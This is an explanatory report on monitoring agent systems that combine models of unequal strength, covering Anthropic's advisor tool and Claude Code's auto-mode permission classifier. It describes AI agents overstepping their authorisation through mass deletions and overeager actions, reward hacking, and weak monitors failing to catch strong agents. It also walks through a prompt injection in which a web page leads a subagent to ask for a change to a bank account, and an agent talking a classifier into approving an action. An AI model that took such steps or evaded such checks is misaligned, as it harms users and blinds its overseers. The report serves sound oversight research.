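# Monitoring AI agent systems built from models of unequal capability

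## What a mixed-model agent system is and what can be watched in it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools to act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. A mixed-model agent system uses several models, usually of different capability, on one task. A strong and expensive model may plan, cheaper ones may carry out the plan, and another may check the results. Whoever is responsible for such a system needs to know what it is doing, and it is common to have an AI model read the system's activity as it runs. This is harder than monitoring a single agent, because one model may carry out what another decided, and the model doing the checking may be weaker than the one it checks.

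### Agents, scaffolds and components

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model, the tool calls available to it, a memory, and a rule π for choosing what to do next. At step t, the rule takes the history so far, h(t), and yields an action, a(t) = π(h(t)). The environment, which might be a file system or a website, returns an observation, o(t). Appending a(t) and o(t) to the history gives h(t+1), which the rule uses to choose the next action. The saved record of a run is the agent's transcript, which holds the messages, tool calls and results, and sometimes the model's reasoning.

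The model in this loop only produces text. Ordinary software called the scaffold does the rest: it passes the model its inputs, runs the tools the model calls and routes its messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as the model and scaffolding together. Actions and messages pass through the scaffold, so whoever runs it can keep a copy of them for monitoring.

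A component is one model in its role within the system. Suppose a small firm's billing program rounds some invoices incorrectly, and the firm uses three components to fix it. The planner, a strong model, reads the request and the code and writes instructions. The worker, a weak model, edits the files. The checker, also a weak model, compares each edit with the instruction behind it and either accepts the edit or sends it back. A handoff occurs whenever one component passes a task or a result to another. The firm rents the planner and the checker from different companies. The worker is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and the firm runs it on its own machines.

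### Why builders mix models

The plainest reason to mix models is to save money. *Dr. MAS* (2026) compared two versions of a system that answers questions by searching. The first used a model with 7 billion parameters in every role. The second kept that model only as the top-level verifier and used models with 3 billion parameters, which cost a fifth as much per unit of text, to search and answer. Performance was nearly the same, but the second version cost 41.8% less in total and cut waiting time by 31.6%. Suppliers cater to this kind of saving. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) lists four generally available models from Anthropic alone, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, and also covers using them together.

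Teams also combine models for reasons other than cost. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed systems. Half of the interviewed teams combined models, as did 59% of the surveyed systems, though only 22 builders answered that question. Some teams needed specialized models. Voice agents paired a speech model with a language model, and scientific teams paired a chemistry model with a general one. At least one team kept an old model running beside a new one because its prompts and scaffold had been built around the old model's behavior and broke when the model changed. A system can also end up with models from different suppliers without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues describe business units that automate their work separately and then find that the personnel agent has to deal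 with the agents of the IT and finance departments. Those departments may have bought their agents from different companies.

Researchers disagree about which component should get the strong model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) favours the planner. With an 8-billion-parameter planner that reasoned before acting, its system scored 23.0 on GAIA, a test for general assistants, when the workers had 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6 when they had 32 billion. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on a web-browsing test with commercial models from 2025. In all three model families they tried, strong workers under a weak planner beat weak workers under a strong one. Centrally directed teams of mixed strength scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model. The models and tests differ enough that both results may hold.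 An overseer can therefore infer little about a component's capability, or how much the outcome depends on it, from whether it is called a planner or a worker.

### Three arrangements

In an orchestrator-with-workers system, one component divides up the task, assigns the parts to workers and collects their results. In an executor-with-advisor system, one component acts and consults another that only advises. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* describes a system of this kind, in which the advisor, typically the stronger model, receives the full conversation and returns guidance. In a system of equals, no agent is in charge, and the agents message one another directly and settle on an answer by discussion or vote.

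The billing system is an orchestrator system with an added checker. The arrangement determines whether an overseer has to look for a decision upstream of the worker, beside the executor, or across a long exchange among equals.

### What an overseer can read

The overseer is the person or organisation answerable for the system. A monitor is a model or program that reviews what agents do and flags or blocks what looks wrong. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors. How well monitoring can work depends partly on the system being monitored. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this property monitorability, the degree to which an observer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

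Suppose the billing program contains a check that rejects discounts above 100%. The planner wrongly concludes that a newer part of the program does the same job, so its instructions for the rounding fault include an order to delete the old check as redundant. The worker deletes it, and the checker accepts the edit because it matches the instruction. Five kinds of evidence are relevant to this episode.

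Actions are the tool calls and their results. They are the most solid evidence, because an agent can change things only through actions. The firm's log shows that the worker removed eleven lines from a file, but it doesn't record why, and removing a redundant check looks the same in the log as removing the only check. The firm usually has this record, whichever company made the model, because its own scaffold ran the tool.

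Messages between components show who asked for what. Here they show that the planner asked for the deletion, which the worker's actions alone could not show. But they leave out most of the planner's context. Kim and colleagues point out that when agents split work, they have to share context through messages, and some of it gets lost. The planner may have read forty files and passed on one sentence. Multi-agent systems also produce more to read. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a centrally directed team took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Summaries help only up to a point. The five developers of multi-agent systems whom Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) consulted for *InconLens* wanted overviews but also insisted on the original logs, including each agent's inputs and outputs. The firm can keep those logs for all three components as long as it runs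 the scaffold that connects them.

The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. The firm might find the faulty step, the claim that the newer code already covers discounts, in the planner's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with authors from several leading AI companies and AISI, recommends reading this text for signs of an intent to misbehave, but grants that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found in its tests that monitoring the chain of thought outperformed monitoring actions alone, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. The chain of thought leaves out whatever a model works out without writing it down. Often the text itself is also missing, because the supplier of a closed model decides whether customers receive the reasoning in full,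 in summary or not at all. The billing firm has all of the worker's reasoning because it runs that model itself, but it may have only a summary of the planner's reasoning, which it needs to find the faulty step.

Activations are the numbers inside a model as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them instead of the text. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by cheating the test instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, and the company built probes that detect the cheating as it happens. Such a probe scores only the property its makers trained it on and doesn't explain the score. A probe for cheating would probably find nothing in the billing case, where the planner simply got the code wrong. Activations are also available to the fewest people,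 because reading them requires running the model. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, whose activations only the supplier can normally read. The planner's supplier could probe the planner but not the worker. This also hinders methods that detect collusion by comparing several agents' activations.

Anyone, including the customer, can see the final result, and sometimes that is enough to tell whether the work is right. Pan and colleagues found that code is unusual because compilers and test suites give quick feedback, whereas builders of insurance agents may learn of an error only through a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval. Even quick feedback covers only what somebody thought to test. The repaired billing program rounds correctly and passes its tests, but nobody notices the missing check until a clerk types 150 instead of 15. By then, nobody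 can tell from the result which component went wrong.

The value of this evidence also changes as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that, in AISI's tests of frontier models before release, many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better base models were better at unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor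 through their reasoning. If so, the strongest model in a mixed system will tend to have the least informative written reasoning.

Builders have some control over how easy their models are to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is then easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing power overall, so a builder who mixed models to save money would lose some of the saving.

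### When the monitor is weaker than the agent it watches

Suppose the firm uses its checker to monitor the planner and, for once, has the planner's complete transcript, which includes the false claim about the newer code. To recognise that the claim is false, the checker has to follow a discount through the same files as the planner did and notice that the newer code handles only one class of customer. Even though nothing is hidden from it, the checker may be unable to do this because of the capability gap, the difference in ability between a monitor and what it monitors.

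More computing power can make up part of that difference. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that weak monitors of strong agents did better when they had more computing power to think about each case. Access to the agent's chain of thought also helped, and it increased the benefit of the extra computing power. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the replies improved results further.

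A wide gap is also partly a choice. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the typical monitor is one frontier agent reading another's actions and reasoning, and monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models. But a firm that rents its models has an obvious reason to save money on the checker, which runs on every edit, while the planner runs perhaps once per job. A builder can instead save money on the other roles and use the stronger model for verification, as the system in *Dr. MAS* does.

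### When the monitor watches a component that another one directs

If the checker goes back to monitoring the worker, it can miss the planner's mistake even if it is as capable as the planner. It reads an instruction that describes the check as redundant, reasoning from the worker that repeats this, and an edit that removes the right lines. None of this shows an error by the worker. The mistake is in the planner's transcript, which the checker does not receive. A very capable checker might find the mistake by reading the rest of the code, but it would then be repeating the planner's work.

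This is an instance of Reid and colleagues' general point that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe. It also affects failure attribution, the task of working out which component caused a system to fail and at which step. An investigator with only the worker's transcript would probably blame the worker.

The firm's original billing system has both problems, because its weak checker watches a worker that a stronger model directs. A better checker still wouldn't have access to the planner's reasoning, and the current checker might not understand that reasoning even if it had access. AI control research tests weaker, trusted models as checks on stronger, suspected ones. Makins and colleagues found in July 2026 that monitors of single agents catch less when a harmful task is divided among several agents.

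### Detection rate and false-positive rate

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both are needed to judge a monitor, since one that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

Suppose the worker makes 1,010 edits in a month, and 10 of them are harmful. The checker flags 8 of the harmful edits and 50 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Someone at the firm must review 58 flagged edits to find the 8 harmful ones, about one in seven. Harmful cases are usually rare, so even a low false-positive rate can make most flags false alarms, and a reviewer who sees that many may start to skim.

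Both rates also depend on what counts as harmful. If the firm labels an edit harmful only when it departs from its instruction, the edit that deleted the discount check counts as harmless, and the checker is scored as correct for letting it through. If the firm instead judged harm over the whole system's run, letting the same edit through would count as a miss.

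## Anthropic's advisor tool: a stronger model steering a weaker one

Anthropic's advisor tool lets developers who build agents on Claude models set up an executor-with-advisor system, usually with a cheaper model as the executor. Anthropic released the tool in April 2026, and it was still in beta that December. The advisor can set the course of a job without taking any action itself.

### How a consultation works

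Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, describes how the tool works. The developer sends a request that names the executor and lists its tools, including the advisor. The executor starts work by reading files or running searches, and at some point it calls the advisor. It chooses only when to call and passes no input. Anthropic's servers assemble what the advisor reads: the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The advisor therefore works from the record itself rather than a summary by the executor.

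The advisor reasons and writes its advice. The servers discard the reasoning and pass the advice to the executor, which resumes the job. This all happens within one request. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the launch announcement, describes three possible replies: a plan, a correction or a stop signal. The advisor has no tools, so it can't open a file to check a claim in the transcript. It writes nothing for the user, and its stop signal takes effect only if the executor acts on it. If the call fails, for instance because the transcript is too long for the advisor, the executor receives an error and continues without advice.

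Anthropic says the advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while the advisor's total output is 1,400 to 1,800 tokens. So roughly two thirds of what the advisor writes is reasoning that neither the executor nor the developer receives.

The executor's instructions partly determine how much weight it gives the advice. For coding, Anthropic suggests a prompt instructing the executor to consult the advisor before its first substantive step, when it is stuck or about to change approach, and when it believes it has finished. Under this prompt, the executor should give the advice "serious weight" but depart from it if a step fails in practice or a file contradicts a specific claim. If its own evidence conflicts with the advice, it should consult the advisor again before changing course. It should not treat a passing test of its own as evidence against the advice.

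The advisor also gives advice only when the executor calls it. Anthropic found that executors do this too rarely on some kinds of work, especially coding, unless the prompt steers them to. An advisor is therefore a poor substitute for a monitor, because an executor that misses a problem may never call the advisor about it.

### Results and permitted pairs

When Anthropic launched the advisor tool on April 9, 2026, it reported tests with Claude Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with the advisor than alone, and the cost per task fell by 11.9%. Adding an expensive model can lower the total cost because the advisor writes little and a good plan can shorten the job. But Sonnet's thinking was on when it worked alone and off when it had the advisor, which may account for some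 of the saving.

The comparison is cleaner for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, because thinking was off in every run. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. With the advisor, it still scored 29% below Sonnet alone but cost 85% less per task. Haiku ran every search itself, but the advice accounted for more than half of its score with the advisor. A monitor that judged the system's ability by that of the model taking the actions would have badly underestimated it.

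Newer models have since replaced these. Anthropic now requires the advisor to be at least as capable as the executor, with Sonnet 4.6 as the minimum. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can advise any supported executor, and the weakest executors can also use advisors as weak as Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 5.5. One example in the documentation pairs a Sonnet 5 executor with an Opus 5.5 advisor. Equally capable models can advise each other, but Anthropic notes that the benefit shrinks as the executor's capability approaches the advisor's.

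### A strong orchestrator with weaker workers

Anthropic describes the advisor arrangement as an inversion of the common system in which a strong orchestrator directs weaker workers. Anthropic's own Research feature uses the common system. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes how that feature's lead agent plans its approach to the user's question and saves the plan to memory in case the conversation exceeds the model's 200,000-token limit. The lead agent then creates subagents, which search separately and report back. It combines their findings and either creates more subagents or finishes, after which another agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

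Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a commentary on that account, quotes the company as saying that the lead agent needs to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The lead agent starts three to five subagents at a time. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. Early versions made delegation mistakes, such as creating 50 subagents for a simple query.

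In Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 with subagents on Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic also found that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more searching, regardless of which model led.

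The two arrangements leave records of the strong model's influence in different places. In the research system, the strong model directs the workers through written assignments, which a monitor can compare with what each worker did. The workers receive little information beyond their assignments, and the lead agent receives only what they report. With the advisor tool, the stronger model receives the executor's whole transcript and sends back a few hundred tokens. That reply is the only direct evidence of what the stronger model decided, so a monitor that can't read it loses a great deal.

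### A small model advising a larger one

Anthropic's rule that the advisor must be at least as capable as the executor is a product decision, and a weaker model can also advise a stronger one. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open-weight models to advise large models that outsiders can use but not modify. The small model reads a task and writes advice, which the software adds to the large model's prompt. The large model answers, and a program scores the answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the small model, so that it gradually learns to write advice that leads to higher scores. In a variant for harder tasks, the large model makes a first attempt, and the advisor reads it before advising on a revision.

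One task was to work out a person's tax from their financial details and the filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 64.8% correctly alone and 76.8% with a trained advisor. The same advisor raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a stronger model not used in the training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set held only 25 cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On software problems, a different advisor cut the average number of steps Gemini 3 Pro took from 31.7 to 26.3 without affecting how many problems it solved. The researchers also had a model with 3 billion parameters advise one with 7 billion on translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. The larger model's score for similarity to a reference translation rose from 31.2 to 39.0. Advice did not significantly improve results in mathematics, where the advisor had little useful information to add.

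An advisor can also make a larger model worse. Before training, the tax advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, which Asawa and colleagues attribute to a low-quality prompt for revision. In another experiment, an untrained advisor told to save steps reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of software problems it solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%.

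The experiments on personal preferences raise a different problem for monitoring. The researchers gave each of several users a preferred review length and left it out of the prompts. The advisor learned the lengths from the scores alone and steered the larger model towards them. A monitor that examined only the developer's instructions and the larger model's output would have missed the source of the pattern, which was stated in plain language in the advice. An overseer who concentrated on the most capable component would have paid too little attention to the advisor that was steering it.

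### What Anthropic returns and logs

Whether a developer can read the advice depends on the advisor model. The response contains advice from Opus 4.8 as plain text, but advice from Opus 5.5 is encrypted in the same field, and the developer's software sends it back with the next request so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it for the executor. In both cases the usage record shows that a consultation took place, which model gave the advice and how many tokens it read and wrote, but the advisor's reasoning is missing. Anthropic says it stores nothing on its servers after the response, except with what it calls covered models.

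Anthropic also offers a service called Managed Agents, in which it runs the scaffold as well as the models. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains that the log records each consultation as a separate thread, with events for its start, the delivery of the advice and its end, and keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. But a consultation produces no tool-use event on the main agent's record, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss it. Some advisor models give advice that the customer can't read, and the log then contains a placeholder instead. Some executors can pair only with these advisors, so a customer who wants readable advice may have to change the executor too. Anthropic can also change whether a model's advice is readable without changing the interface.

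Managed Agents also lets the main agent both consult an advisor and delegate work to subagents, which cannot consult the advisor themselves. The main agent may then turn the advisor's advice into an ordinary instruction to a subagent, whose thread would contain the instruction but not the advice behind it.

In *Advisor*, a worked example from Anthropic (Avilla, 2026), a Sonnet 5 agent designs the part of a payments service that handles refunds, with Opus 5 as its advisor. The log records one consultation, which cost 7 of the session's 21 cents, but shows a placeholder instead of the advice. The agent still receives the advice, because redaction changes "what you observe, not what the agent uses", as Avilla puts it. The agent then lists what it changed as a result, including adding a second safeguard against paying the same refund twice.

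The agent listed its changes because its instructions required it to. Other developers could include the same instruction, which would give a monitor some account of the advice. But the executor writes that account, and because the original advice is withheld, a reader can't tell whether the list is complete or whether the advisor asked for each change.

### One mistaken deletion and three monitors

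Suppose the billing firm replaces its planner and worker with an advisor and an executor. The executor's job is to remove duplicate invoices. It finds 340 pairs with the same customer, amount and date, and consults the advisor. The advisor replies that a network fault made the program send the same invoice twice in each case, and that the executor should delete the second invoice in all 340 pairs. The executor deletes them, but 25 were for genuine second orders. The order numbers would have shown this, but the executor had not looked them up and the advisor had no tools to do so.

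A monitor that reads only actions sees a database query followed by a large deletion. It may well flag the deletion because of its size, which would be correct. But the actions don't show why the executor deleted the invoices, so the monitor would naturally attribute the mistake to the executor.

If the monitor also reads the advice, it can see that the deletion depends on the claim that a network fault produced every second invoice. It can search the transcript for support, find no order numbers, and hold the deletion until somebody checks the order numbers. It can also tell that the executor was following a recommendation, which matters when an investigator assigns blame. It still can't tell how the advisor arrived at the claim.

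The advisor's reasoning could settle that. It might show that the advisor noticed the missing order numbers, assumed a network fault because that is the usual cause, and left its doubt out of the advice. Or it might show that the advisor misread an error log and was confident, or that it planned to damage the firm's records. The advice could be word for word the same in all three cases. The published material on Anthropic's tool, its research system and the Berkeley experiments doesn't show an advisor steering with ill intent, but an ordinary mistake is enough to cause the loss here.

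With Opus 5.5 as the advisor, the firm's monitor would have the actions and a record that a consultation took place. With Opus 4.8, it would also have the advice, but it wouldn't have the reasoning in either case. The firm could still require a check of every large deletion, whichever model recommended it, as Claude Code's auto mode checks risky actions.

To learn how much the advisor affected the outcome, the firm could repeat the job on a copy of its database, ten times with the advisor and ten times without. If the executor deleted the genuine invoices in nine runs with the advisor and one run without it, the advice probably caused the deletions. If it deleted them in nine runs of each kind, the executor would probably have made the mistake alone, and the advisor merely failed to prevent it. The firm could make this comparison even if it couldn't read the advice.

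## Claude Code's auto mode: checking actions and handoffs between agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. In its auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those that the user doesn't seem to have authorised. The agent can't carry out a blocked action, whereas an executor can ignore advice from the advisor tool.

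### Why Anthropic replaced the human check

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 design account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of requests stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence of this than a high approval rate, which doesn't prove it because most requests are for harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command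 replaced one ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, as it would if testers were growing fatigued.

Many users had already given up on being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a research preview for its Team plan, and opened it to all users on July 10 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer in the article still checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. Most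 governance documents still name a human as the approver, according to Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, quoted in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode*.

### How an action gets approved

The first defence checks what the agent reads. A file, web page or command output may contain instructions planted to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans incoming results before they reach the agent. If something looks like an attack, the agent still receives the content, but the probe adds a warning to distrust it and keep to what the user asked for.

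The second defence covers what the agent does. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, as of November 2026, sets out a fixed order of decisions. The user's own rules come first, so a rule against a command blocks it without involving a model. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Next, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, except for a list of sensitive ones, because developers can review the edits later in their version history. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents.

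The classifier is a language model with a long set of instructions. The March version had more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping review. Its hardest task is deciding whether the user authorised a particular action, which is a narrower question than whether the action serves the user's goal. For example, under Anthropic's instructions, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete them in bulk.

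Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the classifier outputs a single token, to block or to allow, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. Most actions pass this stage, so most checks are quick and use little compute. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests on ordinary work, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

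When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry rather than ending the session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the March design, a run with no user present ended at that point. By November, such a run continued without the blocked action.

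### Which model does the checking

At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which model the agent used, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The agent could be Sonnet 4.6 or the stronger Opus 4.6. By November, the default classifier was Sonnet 5, and the agent could be a later Sonnet, an Opus or one of the more capable Fable models. A user who picks a stronger agent doesn't automatically get a stronger classifier, so the capability gap between the two grows.

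If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the session's own model does the checking instead, or an Opus model does if the agent is a Fable. Since release 2.1.302, users can choose the classifier model. Anthropic has also been moving reviews onto its own servers, and where it has, Sonnet 5 handles only the calls that the server doesn't cover.

### Why each end of a handoff needs its own check

In auto mode, the classifier checks a subagent's work when the main agent assigns the task, whenever the subagent proposes an action that needs review, and when it returns its report.

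Suppose a developer at the billing firm asks Claude Code why the invoice tests run slowly. The main agent concludes that the shared database holds too many old records and tells a subagent to delete every invoice from before 2020. This instruction appears in the subagent's transcript where a user's request normally would. A classifier that checked only that transcript would see that the deletion matches the instruction and would probably allow it. But when the main agent delegates the task, the classifier can still see that the developer asked only for an explanation, so it can block the assignment before the subagent starts.

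Suppose the main agent asks a subagent to read the payment provider's web pages and summarise how refunds work. The classifier rightly allows this. But one of the pages contains planted instructions, and the subagent follows them, writing a report that tells the main agent to change the bank account into which customers pay. The check at delegation couldn't catch this because the subagent hadn't read the page yet. There was also no harmful command to block while the subagent worked, because it only read pages and wrote a report. When the report comes back, the classifier can detect that an instruction to change a bank account doesn't belong in a summary about refunds.

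The classifier can refuse an assignment when the main agent delegates it, but when a subagent returns a suspect report, the classifier can only put a security warning at the top. The main agent still receives the report, because discarding it would waste good work after every false alarm. The warning helps only if the main agent heeds it, although any command the main agent then proposes still goes through the usual sequence of decisions.

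Anthropic has changed these checks since March. In the design account, the return check covers the subagent's actions, and by November it also covered the final report. The account presents the delegation check as part of the original design, but as of September, Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* says that releases before 2.1.178 didn't evaluate the task description before a subagent started. From release 2.1.222, the classifier also reviews messages that agents send one another while they work.

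The delegation check partly addresses the problem of monitoring one component while another directs it. In the earlier billing case, the classifier could have detected that nobody had asked the planner to delete the discount check. It couldn't have determined whether newer code made the old check redundant, because it doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read. A mistake within an authorised task can pass all three checks.

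### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code removes all other text the agent has written, along with the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic says it withholds the agent's own text from the classifier mainly because that text could persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. For example, an agent about to cancel a job on a shared cluster might write that the job is certainly its own, or that the user implicitly approved the step earlier, and the classifier might believe it. This can happen even when the agent is honestly mistaken. Anthropic also strips out tool results, to keep planted instructions from reaching the classifier.

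Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs on its collection of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier perform worse. Given only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons.

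In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the commentator thezvi sees a further benefit in keeping any form of pressure off the chain of thought. Penalising a model for what it writes while reasoning could make that reasoning less informative. A block does not itself train the model, so this risk would matter mainly if Anthropic later trained models on sessions that contained blocks.

Without the agent's chain of thought, the classifier loses evidence of intent. When an agent deletes a log file, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the aim was to free disk space or to hide a failed test. Anthropic responds that reading the chain of thought and checking actions complement each other, because reading the chain of thought can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, while checking actions can stop a harmful action whatever the reasoning looks like.

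Anthropic's test seems to conflict with the finding in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading the chain of thought helps monitors. The results probably differ because they involve different kinds of failure. Anthropic describes an overeager agent's reasoning as containing nothing hostile and looking like sensible problem-solving, so a monitor reading it would find little to flag and could easily be persuaded by it.

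Without tool results, the classifier also can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March but has since had Claude Code supply some of the missing facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. Ordinary software does these checks, so the agent can't slant the results.

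### What the error rates measure

Anthropic published two sets of figures, in March and August 2026, and they come from different tests.

| Published | Test set | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| March | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| March | Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
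| August | Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| August | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not given | 7% missed, down from 12% before Anthropic's fixes |
| August | Prompt injections by Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | 720 attempts | None succeeded |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", because those actions came from real sessions. There were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The second stage accounts for much of the 17%, since the first stage alone missed 6.6% of the same actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. The rate fell from 17% in March to 11% in August, but the commands were different, so the fall doesn't measure an improvement.

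The August experiment compared auto mode directly with people. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. But the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work from those who didn't.

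The Trajectory Labs result shows little about auto mode itself. Even with the permission checks off, Anthropic's latest models let through an average of only 0.09% of the attacks, so there were almost no attacks left for auto mode to stop. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% from Apollo's attacks as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's failures.

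Independent researchers found far higher error rates when requests were vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on operations work such as cleaning up old files, using requests that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear. They examined 253 actions and found that auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far. Among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work tested and don't consider the results contradictory.

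*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) helps to explain the difference. It used the same set of operations tasks, with a Sonnet 5 classifier checking a Sonnet 5.5 agent. The classifier missed 13 of 24 actions that were out of bounds and blocked 19 of 52 that were allowed. The study also tested the equivalent checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, the user might have asked the agent to remove old files without saying that it should remove only the user's own.

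Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. For actions that broke a rule the original request had left unstated, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%. Its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. Stronger checking models did not reliably miss fewer actions. In a separate comparison across nine models, showing the checker the tool results helped only when the request stated the limits. The average miss rate then fell from 9% to 2%, but under the original requests it rose from 58% to 62%. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs. A more exact request may therefore help a user of auto mode more than a better classifier would.

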